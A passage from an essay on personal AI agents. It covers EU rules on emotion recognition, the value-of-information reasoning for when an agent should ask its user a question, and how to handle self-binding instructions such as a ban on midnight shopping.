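Applied to a personal agent in December 2026, the rules on emotion recognition work out roughly as follows:

| What the agent does | For a private user | For an employee at work |
|---|---|---|
| Infers low mood from the wording of messages | Not covered | Not covered by the ban |
| Infers low mood from typing rhythm, voice or heart rate | Notice required now, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions |
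| Infers fatigue from sleep or heart rate | Not covered | Not covered by the ban |
| Infers a hard day from the calendar | Not covered | Not covered by the ban |

Data protection law still applies to every row. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that in 2022, before the AI Act existed, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The authority treated the results as ordinary personal data and did not need to classify them as biometric.

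A spoken request for dinner can fall into different categories, depending on what the agent uses and what it infers. If the agent reads only a transcript, it is working from text. If it hears the user's voice and concludes that they are tired, it has inferred a physical state. If it concludes from the voice that they are sad, it has recognised an emotion, and the company running it would probably have to tell the user. If the agent judged the mood of a friend on the other end of a call, the company would have to tell the friend too.

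An office assistant that transcribes a meeting might, as a side effect, register that someone sounds angry. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the workplace ban applies when inferring emotions is only a secondary function. A company that wants its agent to adapt to tired employees could avoid the question by using the calendar, rather than voice analysis, to see that someone has had six hours of meetings.

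These rules restrict text the least, even though the mismatch in *GenAI-DBT* is a reason to distrust it as a signal. They make more sense as a limit on intrusion than as a way to favor accurate signals, because people choose what they write but have little control over their heart rate.

### Sparing the user questions and exploiting a weak moment

The case for sensing is that people tire of being asked how they feel. *EmoPhone* reduced its daily prompts from 15 to 12 and then to 10 to lighten the burden on participants. Participants in Zhu and colleagues' study completed only 69% of the surveys, even though they could earn up to $150. An unpaid user would probably answer fewer, especially on the evenings when the answers mattered most.

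A user who agrees to share personal information may not want the agent to use it. When the model had ordinary instructions, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the answer that used memories about them in 39% of comparisons and the one without in 42%. When the model was told to use personal context whenever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. The researchers chose pairs in which memories made a large difference, and the study was not about mood, so users might feel differently about an agent that acts on their mood without mentioning it, such as when ordering food.

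The more serious objection is that a seller could use the same information against the user. In experiments by Lerner, Li and Weber, sad people gave up more money to be paid immediately, so a company that knew when someone was sad could offer them an expensive cash advance then.

A detector that is too weak to help the user may still be good enough for a seller. If an agent wrongly infers a low mood, the user gets the wrong dinner, whereas a seller who makes the same mistake has only shown an advertisement on an ordinary evening. Suppose a user accepts an offer on 4% of low evenings and 2% of others. Offers made at random would succeed 2.4% of the time. With the detector that is right in 47% of its alarms, offers made only on flagged evenings would succeed 2.9% of the time, or about 22% more often. If only 30% of the alarms were right, these offers would still succeed about 8% more often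 than random ones.

Spotify received a patent in 2021 for inferring a listener's emotional state, age and gender from sound in order to personalise content, according to Pereira and Rodrigues (2025) in *Emotion Recognition Technology and Fundamental Rights*. The patent does not show that Spotify uses the method, and Pereira and Rodrigues say that emotion recognition is not yet widespread on entertainment platforms.

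The AI Act separately prohibits certain manipulative and exploitative practices, but the Bundesnetzagentur says that applying these bans requires a case-by-case assessment. A user would not learn from a notice that a watch infers mood that an offer was timed to match it. The high-risk category does not depend on who benefits. Under the Commission's draft, a mood-monitoring watch is high-risk even if only its wearer sees the results.

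Consent would protect users better if it covered how the data is used as well as which sensor collects it. A user could let the agent use last night's sleep data to choose dinner, but forbid it to keep the result or pass it to a shop. The Commission already requires something similar under the medical and safety exceptions, which bar companies from using workplace data for any other purpose. For a personal agent, such a limit matters most when the company that runs it also earns money from what the user buys.

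## When an assistant should ask and when it should act

When an assistant detects signs that its user may be tired, it can act on them, ask about them or do nothing. Software designers faced this choice long before language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz described LookOut, a program that offered to schedule meetings based on a person's email. LookOut could act, ask or stay silent, and it chose the option with the highest expected utility.

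Some invented values show how such a choice works:

| | User wants a meeting scheduled | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −6 |
| Ask | 8 | −1 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants a meeting scheduled, acting scores 16p − 6 points on average, asking scores 9p − 1, and staying silent scores 0. Silence is best when p is below about 11%, asking is best between 11% and 71%, and acting is best above that. The thresholds depend on how much harm a mistake does. If an unwanted meeting scored −20 instead of −6, perhaps because the assistant also emailed a client, acting would be best only when p was above about 90%.

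An assistant can also learn from its user's reactions when to stay silent. In *ProPerSim*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a home assistant that decides at regular intervals whether to suggest anything. Simulated users with 32 different personalities rated it on four yes-or-no criteria, including the timing and frequency of its suggestions. Its average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4 as it learned. The ratings came from a language model, though human reviewers judged about 91% of a sample reasonable.

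### The value of an answer

Recent research usually states the rule in terms of the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before acting, compared with acting at once:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) · max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

Here y is a possible answer to question q, P(y) is the probability of that answer, and EU(a | y) is the expected value of action a once the agent has heard y. The sum covers all possible answers, and each "max" picks the best available action. The agent should ask if VoI(q) is greater than the value lost by asking.

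Suppose a user is tired on 30% of evenings and wants something other than the usual noodles then. A meal that matches the user's state is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 2, and asking a question subtracts 1 for the user's time and patience. Always ordering the noodles is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 on average. If the user answers reliably, the agent can always order the right meal, which is worth 10. The agent should ask, because the answer adds 2.4 and asking subtracts only 1.

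Fairly small changes reverse this decision:

| Situation | Acting now | Acting after the answer | Value of the answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable answer | 7.6 | 10 | 2.4 | Ask |
| Answer right 80% of the time | 7.6 | 8.4 | 0.8 | Act |
| A cue lowers the chance of tiredness to 5% | 9.6 | 10 | 0.4 | Act |
| User can correct a wrong order for 1.5 | 9.55 | 10 | 0.45 | Act |

The second row matters because people often predict their later wishes poorly. The user's answer must be right at least 82.5% of the time for asking to be worthwhile here. An answer that was right only 70% of the time would be worth nothing, because the agent would do just as well by always ordering noodles.

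If answers are reliable, the agent should ask whenever the chance of tiredness is between 12.5% and 87.5%. A weak detector will seldom move the chance outside that range. If a user's mood is low on one evening in five, a detector as informative as the phone data described earlier would raise the chance of low mood from 20% to about 30% when it gave an alarm and lower it to about 16% when it did not. The agent would ask in both cases, so it would gain nothing from the detector.

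The value of asking depends as much on the stakes as on the uncertainty. The user introduced earlier is exhausted on one evening in ten and prefers soup by 3 points on those evenings, so asking every night would gain an average of only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points each time.

An answer can also tell the agent something about the user without helping it choose. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers could not affect the choice, whereas asking when they have to arrive could settle it. For tonight's dinner, "soup or noodles?" is likewise a better question than "are you tired?", because the second leaves the agent to work out what a tired user wants.

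### Agents that estimate the value of their questions

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash apply this rule. Before each question, the model assigned probabilities to the things the user might want. It then worked out how each possible answer would change those probabilities, and whether the answer would improve its decision enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

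The researchers used four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping from an incomplete request. They compared the rule with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model was confident enough, and simply telling the model to ask when necessary. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows average scores for Gemini on the animal and disease tasks combined, after subtracting the cost of questions:

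| Cost of each question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

This comparison was demanding because Dong and colleagues tried nine settings for the alternatives and reported the best one at each cost. But at the highest cost, the model would have done better by never asking. With accurate probabilities, the rule should do no worse on average than acting at once, since it allows only questions worth more than they cost. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

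Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also account for the possibility that the user will correct a mistake. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It simulates how the user would answer a question and, where the user can respond to a finished attempt, how they would correct it. The agent then asks or acts, depending on which has the higher net expected value.

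The first test used 2,000 ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked the user 1.3 to 2.8 times as many. In another version, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, only REVOIR then needed fewer questions and corrections in total. The other methods asked more questions, even though corrections had made many of them unnecessary.

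Longer reasoning did not have the same effect. When GPT-5.4-mini decided whether to ask, it asked very few questions at reasoning efforts above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to write a better answer without checking whether it had understood the question.

The second test, ADAPT, is closer to a personal agent's work. The agent prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR could see examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

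ADAPT sets the penalty for asking a question at only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. The agent therefore asked few questions mainly because it expected little benefit from more, rather than to save the user's time. A larger penalty would be more realistic for someone who has just come home from work.

The value of an answer also depends on what the agent does with it. In the HabitusMem tests, agents sometimes ignored a limit written in the user's record. An agent that ignored an answer in the same way would interrupt the user for nothing. Huang and colleagues measure this value by running an agent from the same point in a conversation, sometimes with a question and sometimes without, and comparing the results. They use the difference to train both the agent and a separate component that decides when to ask. A small model trained this way, Qwen3-4B, had the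 highest average score in all ten test settings.

### Early and late questions

The calculation so far treats dinner as a single decision, but an agent planning a trip makes dozens, and each may depend on the ones before. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested how much the timing of an answer matters. They took 84 tasks with one piece of information missing and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the task normally required. The agents could not ask for it themselves. Over more than 6,000 runs, the researchers recorded how often an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. Some of the results:

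| Task and missing information | Known from the start | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools, goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Using online tools, data source | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Repairing code, goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Repairing code, data source | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

When agents used online tools, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through hardly helped, because they had already done much of the wrong task. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually.

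Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer in the second half of a task is worse than none. The table only partly supports this. In the code repairs, even the latest answers were better than none. In the clearest case of harm, the success rate was 25% with a late answer and 33% with none, a difference of about two successes among 28 combinations of task and model.

In the same study, three models could decide for themselves whether and when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently, though in the Reuters gift trial Muse also set a price limit for shoes without asking.

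An agent planning a weekend away should ask whether the user wants to rest or see the sights before it starts searching. It can ask about a window or aisle seat later, because the answer won't undo any earlier work.

### Several agents and one user

People may also have several agents working for them at once, so one agent's question can delay another's. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a person who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question at a time. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search old records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that does not require it.

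In this model, no score based on a single task can always identify which question the person should answer first. Suppose agent A has an urgent task and a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records, while agent B has a less urgent task and a 10% chance. If these are the only agents, the person should answer A first. If a third agent, C, has a question that only the person can answer, the person should answer B first and let A search, because A will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free to answer C.

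An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it can work while it waits. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an idle agent searches first and asks only if the search fails, so the person has to answer half the time. With one more task to do, the agent asks immediately and keeps searching if the person is unavailable, and the person has to answer 75% of the time. This approach still keeps the combined burden of delays, searches and interruptions as low as possible. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

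Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18% to 31% lower than the costs of three simple rules, such as always asking. In a smaller test, language-model agents chose suppliers and a script answered their questions. When the scripted person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method cost 11% less on average than one that ignored competition between questions. This figure is uncertain because it comes from ten sets of tasks with widely varying results.

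The agents in this model never act on a guess, although guessing was the best choice in three of the four dinner situations. The results therefore apply best to information an agent can't act without, such as a delivery address.

### Answers that serve later sessions

A question may be worth asking if the answer will still help next month, even if it isn't worth asking for tonight's dinner alone. Suppose the agent could learn that the user wants soup whenever they are tired, and that the user mentions being tired on one tired evening in four. The rule would then improve dinner by 8 points on 0.3 × 0.25 = 7.5% of evenings, or 0.6 points an evening on average. If asking the question loses 1 point, the average gain would exceed that loss within two evenings.

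In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask such questions. They invented 20 users with 284 lasting preferences in total, which the users never volunteer. One user, for example, avoids crowded or loud events. The agent first helps with everyday tasks and can ask about anything while doing so. Later it has to act while the user is offline, for example by answering an invitation to a crowded event.

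Eight models chose correctly in only 15.0% to 23.7% of these later tasks, compared with 82.5% to 96.7% when told the relevant preference. Encouraging the models to ask about lasting preferences, or telling them to ask one such question in every session, closed at most 15.5% of the gap. Seven of the eight models followed the stricter instruction, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched one of the user's hidden preferences.

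The benchmark probably makes asking useful questions look harder than it is in practice. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose preferences that a helpful agent would not guess, and each user has only about 14 of them. A question about any other preference counts as a miss, even if a real user's answer would have been useful. But every hidden preference is fixed, while an agent serving a real user would also have to ask when each preference applies, such as whether the user always avoids loud events or only does so after a long week.

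An agent could make this easier by waiting to ask until a relevant occasion arises. If a tired user chooses soup, the agent already knows what to ask about and can say, "Is this what you'd like whenever you're this tired?"

### Users who do not yet know what they want

All these calculations assume that the user has an answer to give. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that users often don't. Someone buying their first hiking boots can state a budget but may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects where they can safely walk. The researchers divide the features of a product into three kinds:

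- **Search features**, such as price, which people can answer questions about straight away.
- **Experience features**, such as a style of neckline, which they can judge only after seeing examples.
- **Credence features**, such as the difference between two fabrics, which someone has to explain first.

In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten of its features. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. They differed in which features they found easy or hard.

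These figures show that people could give an answer, but not that they would have given the same one a week later. Ghafouri and colleagues examined repeated ratings and found many preferences that people seemed to have formed on the spot.

Saracay and colleagues built CoShop, a benchmark in which agents help simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. An agent has up to five turns of conversation before it recommends five items, and it succeeds only if the shopper picks the right one. The shopper judges the items only on features that the agent has helped them form a preference about. No model succeeded more than 56% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it knew all the shopper's preferences in advance, but after a conversation the shopper picked the right item only 27.6% of the time. Agents left important features out of their recommendations and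 did too little to help shoppers work out what they wanted.

CoShop's shoppers are still simpler than real ones. Each has a correct item from the start and never changes their mind, so the agent is helping them discover a fixed preference.

If a tired user replies "I don't know" to an open question about dinner, showing pictures of two dishes may work better. In the dinner example, an answer that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.8, which is too little to justify asking. If seeing the dishes raised the accuracy to 95%, the answer would be worth 2.0 and the agent should ask.

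### What a question costs the user

The value-of-information experiments assume, rather than measure, how much of a burden each question is to the user. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real people. Across 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. An assistant asked up to 15 questions about each description, and participants could stop answering at any time. In half the rounds the assistant was an ordinary small language model, and in the other half it was the same model trained to ask for details users had left out.

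| Average per round | Ordinary model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The trained model also produced pictures closer to the original. Participants answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but they read and wrote more. A penalty of 1 per question would therefore miss much of the difference between a long question and one that needs only a tap. Participants were paid, had a clear goal and could look at the picture throughout, so people ordering dinner may be less patient.

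#### Asking a tired user

Questions are probably most annoying when the user is tired, which is also when the agent most needs the answer. Suppose a question lowers the user's utility by 1 when they are rested and by 4 when they are tired. If there is a 30% chance that they are tired, the average loss is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9, which is still less than the 2.4 gained from a reliable answer.

With the greater burden of asking, a question is worthwhile only when the agent puts the chance that its user is worn out between 20% and 64%, rather than between 12.5% and 87.5%. Most of the change is at the upper end. An agent that is 70% sure its user is worn out should now order the soup without asking, whereas before it should have checked.

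The experiments in this section did not deliberately vary how tired users were, so they cannot show whether 4 is realistic. The study of Swedish nurses found that long shifts changed their decisions very little, but people can decide well and still resent being asked. Pranav M R and colleagues trained one version of their assistant on simulated users who might stop answering at any point. It recovered slightly less of the missing information from such users than the version trained on patient ones (65.9% against 69.1%, when the number of questions was fixed). Practice with impatient users therefore didn't teach it to ask the most valuable questions first.

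Their sessions with real people typically lasted 53 minutes, with the rounds in random order. Comparing early rounds with late ones could show whether people answer fewer questions as they tire, although practice could also affect how many they answer.

A tired user may also give a poor answer, such as "whatever". But if the user says "whatever" mostly when they are worn out, the agent can treat it as a sign of tiredness and order soup.

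#### When approval becomes automatic

The dinner example supports acting when the user can easily correct a mistake, provided the user notices it. Anthropic warns about people tapping through requests, but the warning doesn't show how often they approve requests without reading them.

The calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose the agent proposes noodles every evening and the user reads the request with probability r. On a tired evening, a user who reads it corrects the order at a cost of 1.5, and one who doesn't gets the wrong meal. The average value of dinner is

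0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (8.5r + 2(1 − r)) = 7.6 + 1.95r

If the user always reads the approval request, dinner is worth 9.55 and the agent needn't ask a separate question. If they read it half the time, dinner is worth about 8.6, and asking "soup or noodles?" first would add 1.4, which outweighs the inconvenience of answering. The agent should ask first if the user reads fewer than about 72% of requests. This holds only if the user thinks about the question, which is more likely when there is no "approve" button to tap. Even then, someone in a hurry may pick whichever dish is listed first.

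Each unnecessary request may also make the user less likely to read the next one. An agent that considers requests one at a time will miss this effect, just as an agent in Wang and colleagues' model would if it ignored the other agents waiting for the same person. For example, asking the user to approve a $3 carton of milk could make them more likely to approve a non-refundable hotel booking later without reading the request.

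An agent can look for signs of automatic approval in its own records. If it estimates that its user would prefer soup on 30% of evenings, but the user rejects its proposal of noodles on only 2%, either the estimate is wrong or the user isn't reading the requests. Offering both dishes with neither preselected, and changing their order from night to night, would help show which.

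## Instructions that people give in one state to bind another

A user who knows they approve purchases carelessly late at night can try to take the decision away from their later self. On a Sunday afternoon they tell their agent, "Do not let me shop after midnight." At 1 a.m. on Thursday they find a $300 jacket and say, "Buy it."

The Sunday request is a self-binding instruction, which a person gives in one state to override their own wishes in another. "Soup when I'm exhausted" is not self-binding, because the exhausted user wants the soup too. In the jacket case, the agent must disobey what the user wants in one state or the other. Asking for approval won't help, because the user will approve.

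### A savings account that locks the money away

Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested whether bank customers would bind themselves in a similar way when saving money. They worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients, whom they had randomly divided into three groups. Marketers visited the first group, encouraged them to save and offered them a new account. The second group received the same visit without the offer, and the third received no visit.

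The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, but clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28%) accepted.

After a year, savings in the first group had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more per person than in the group without a visit. This average includes people who turned the account down, and it equals about 81% of what clients had held at the start. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −70 to 890 pesos, and the gain over the group that received only a visit was not statistically significant. The evidence is clearer for the share of people whose savings grew by more than a fifth, a measure less sensitive to a few large savers. That share was 10 percentage points higher than in the group without a visit and 6 points higher than in the group that received only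 a visit.

Half of the accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Ashraf and colleagues call the effect on clients' welfare ambiguous, since clients cannot use locked money for other needs. Few clients seemed eager to withdraw their money, though. Of the 110 clients whose accounts reached their chosen date within the year, 109 left the money where it was, although some may have had too little to bother collecting.

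### Commitments that were too weak

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered the same kind of account at another Philippine bank and found almost the same average gain, about 33 pesos a month compared with 34. But 79% of the people who opened one made no further deposits.

John also offered a stricter account, in which clients promised regular deposits and chose their own penalty for falling behind. It raised average savings by 429 pesos in about four months, nearly three times as much as the first account. But 55% of the people who opened one defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

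Of the 63 people who defaulted, 35 stopped right after the opening deposit. Bad luck doesn't explain the defaults well, because emergencies would have caused them throughout the savings period. John thinks many people underestimated how much pressure they would need, since 80% chose the smallest penalty allowed.

In the model used to explain the snack choices, a weak commitment can leave someone worse off than no commitment. Suppose the jacket brings $100 worth of pleasure tonight and $150 worth of regret later. At one in the morning, a user with β = 0.5 values it at 100 − 0.5 × 150 = $25, so only an immediate penalty above $25 would stop them. If they believed on Sunday that their β was 0.6, they would have expected to value it at only 100 − 0.6 × 150 = $10, and might have chosen a penalty of $15. They would then buy the jacket anyway and lose $65 overall, instead of the $50 they would have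 lost without the penalty.

Other commitments have also helped some people and harmed others. John cites a programme in which smokers deposited money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test. The offer raised the chance of quitting by 3 percentage points, but 66% of those who signed up failed the test and lost their deposits.

An agent can avoid the problem of small penalties by refusing to buy the jacket, but the user can still open a browser and buy it themselves. Even so, people seem to value weak barriers. In the first Philippine study, 167 of the 202 clients paid for a savings box that only the bank had the key to, although it was easy to break open.

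### Directives for a future mental illness

Forced treatment is a hard case because following the earlier instruction and ignoring it can both do serious harm. In a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, a person consents in advance to treatment that they may refuse during a future mental health crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it. A member of the treatment team also signs it. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives.

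*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 932 people in the UK with bipolar disorder, which can cause episodes of mania and severe depression. Of these, 77% said self-binding directives were a good idea, 10% said they were not, and most of the rest were undecided. Of the 463 supporters who gave clear reasons, 89% said that illness distorts people's thinking. One described becoming suicidal during episodes and feeling extraordinarily grateful afterwards not to have acted on it.

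Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, about half raised practical problems, such as changing their mind while well and forgetting to update the plan. Twenty-six said that their thinking during an episode could still be valid, and 26 objected on grounds such as human rights (some gave more than one reason). One opponent enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway.

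These percentages may not hold for people with bipolar disorder in general. Only 5.6% of the people on the charity mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by saying that some people think the directives are a good idea. The question also didn't ask whether respondents would sign one. People in a severe episode are unlikely to fill in an online questionnaire, so the answers mostly reflect the state in which people write directives rather than the state in which clinicians would enforce them. Still, experience of compulsory detention did not seem to turn people against the idea. Among those who gave reasons, 36% of supporters and 25% of opponents had such experience.

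Most respondents assumed that clinicians would enforce a directive only after illness had impaired the person's ability to decide. The user who wants the jacket still has that ability. *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract* (2008) addresses the psychiatric version of this problem, in which a patient is still competent to refuse treatment and others normally have a duty to respect the refusal.

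### Following the present choice

The simplest answer is to buy the jacket, because the user now wants it. The best-known arguments for giving priority to present wishes come from the debate about dementia. A woman who prizes her intellect might sign a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she develops dementia. Once she has it, she might enjoy gardening and music and no longer want to die.

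According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued in 1986 that decisions can affect only the present and the future, so whoever decides for this woman should serve her current interests. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy their lives.

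This argument supports the midnight purchase less than it seems to. Dresser defends a person's present interests, and the user's interests at one in the morning include being able to pay next week's rent. The woman with dementia will not regain her old values, but by breakfast the user may well think as they did on Sunday, and will still have to pay for the jacket.

The encyclopedia also describes the view of the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who argues that how much people should care about their past and future selves depends on how strong their psychological ties to those selves are. These ties are weak in severe dementia but stay strong overnight, so on McMahan's view the user has strong reason to care about the next morning.

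One argument for following the present choice is that the request to buy is a fact, while the morning's regret is only a prediction. But the user may have more than one present wish. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting a person's autonomy means honouring only the desires they still have, and the Sunday rule might pass that test. If the agent asks, "Do you still want your rule about midnight?", the user might say yes and ask for the jacket anyway. Both wishes would then be present, so telling the agent to follow the present choice would not settle which one to follow.

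### Following the considered plan

A second view gives priority to the plan the user made on Sunday. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin points out that what is best for a person with dementia at the time may not make their life better as a whole. He later distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, such as seeing one's children do well. A critical interest can survive if the person stops thinking about it. Dworkin concluded that others should respect the decisions people made, while competent, about their own future dementia, a principle called precedent autonomy.

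Dworkin's principle does not require the agent to refuse the jacket, because a competent person's present autonomy overrides their earlier decision, as the philosopher Zak Kopeikin notes in discussing Dworkin's book *Life's Dominion*. The principle could therefore support a psychiatric directive once an episode has removed the patient's capacity for autonomy, but a tired shopper keeps the right to change their mind. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* itself says that competent adults are free to make poor investments.

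Applying the idea to midnight shopping also requires the claim that a considered plan expresses someone's values better than an impulse does. Some support comes from the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that when people with dementia still have values but cannot work out how to act on them, whoever decides for them should help them do so. A user who still wants to save money at one in the morning but cannot resist the jacket has a much milder form of the same problem.

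People do not always make better decisions when they are calm. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, observe that some people trust choices made in advance because such choices avoid lapses of self-control, while others think that people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment. A rested user might ban weekday takeaways because they have forgotten how it feels to come home with no energy to cook. If they later come home exhausted and ask the assistant to order soup, they are taking into account a tiredness that they overlooked when they set the ban.

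Defenders of the plan can answer that it can rest on a user's own experience, even if calm people are not wiser in general. A user who has regretted eight of their last ten midnight purchases has evidence about how they shop at midnight. Many supporters of psychiatric directives likewise drew on their experience of earlier episodes. This defence is much weaker for a rule that someone adopts on a whim after reading an article about saving money.

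### Setting aside only mistaken choices

Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to judge what is good for a person without deciding in advance which state is wiser. They describe each choice as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is a condition such as the time of choosing, which may affect the choice but does not count as part of what the person gets. They then define

x P* y: the person never chooses y when x is available

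Keeping the money would be better for the user under P* if they chose it whenever they could. Because they would keep the $300 on Sunday but choose the jacket on Thursday, neither option is better under P*, and the conflict remains.

The theory allows an economist to ignore a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood their options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know that traffic comes from the right, but they fail to use that knowledge. Their choice is a mistake because it conflicts with what they choose when they are paying attention.

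The agent could look for similar mistakes. The user may have misread the price, believed a false claim that only one jacket was left, or forgotten that they bought a similar one last month. Correcting the mistake might change their mind. Being tired or wanting the jacket badly would not count as a mistake.

However, many regretted purchases involve no misunderstanding. In the example with β, the user knows exactly how much pleasure and regret to expect and buys the jacket anyway. The theory then does not determine which choice is better, but the agent must still either buy the jacket or not. Bernheim and Rangel would accept this uncertainty instead of inventing a preference that the person's choices do not show. They also have reason to define error narrowly, because a broad definition would let whoever runs the agent override any choice they disliked.

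They consider a further restriction that favours early plans, which is to count only decisions that settle everything at once and ignore those made in stages. The best outcome at the start is then whatever the person would choose at that time. Starting from Sunday, that means no jacket. On Thursday, sticking to the plan is still one of the best outcomes, but no longer the only one.

### Treating both wishes as one preference

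The fourth approach treats the two wishes as parts of one state-dependent preference. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger this way, by letting an option specify what someone will eat in each state of hunger. "Soup when exhausted and noodles when rested" is then a single option, so choosing different dinners on different evenings involves no conflict.

For a purchase with lasting consequences, the agent has to add up its value over time:

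V(x) = Σ u(x, sₜ)

Here sₜ is the user's state at time t. If the consequences end before the state does, every term uses the same state, and the user's present wish determines what the agent should do. If the consequences outlast the state, the agent must also take into account how the user will feel in other states.

Suppose that buying the jacket brings 4 points of excitement tonight. Over the following weeks, wearing it adds 3 points and missing the $300 subtracts 9, so the total is −2. Renting a film for $4 also brings 4 points tonight, and its price and the lost sleep subtract only 1, so the total is 3. On these figures, the agent should rent the film but not buy the jacket, although the Sunday rule bans both. Renting the film still leaves some conflict, because the user will be tired the next day.

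Like the averages for the two dinners, these totals depend on comparing points across states. At one in the morning, the user might insist that they will wear the jacket constantly and hardly miss the money. Calling both wishes parts of one preference does not show in which state the user is right.

Evidence from other occasions can help. If the user has returned seven of their last ten midnight purchases, the agent has good reason to doubt tonight's estimate. If they have kept nine of the ten and use them often, the rule may be stricter than they need.

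### What an enforceable instruction needs

The agent can often avoid choosing between the two wishes by holding the jacket until morning and asking again. Suppose the jacket is worth 10 points if the user still wants it then and −6 if they do not, and waiting reduces the value of a wanted jacket by 1. If q is the chance that they will still want it, buying now is worth 16q − 6 on average and waiting is worth 9q, so waiting is better if q is below about 86%. If the user could return an unwanted jacket and lose only 1.5 points, waiting would be better only if q were below 60%.

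This calculation uses the morning's wish as the standard, which someone who favours the present choice might reject. The agent has a better justification for using it if the user asked for the delay themselves. They might say:

> Until the end of March, don't buy clothes or electronics for me between midnight and 7 a.m. At 9 a.m., show me anything I asked for during those hours. If I cancel this rule, wait 24 hours before you drop it. You can always buy medicine, urgent transport or a room for the night.

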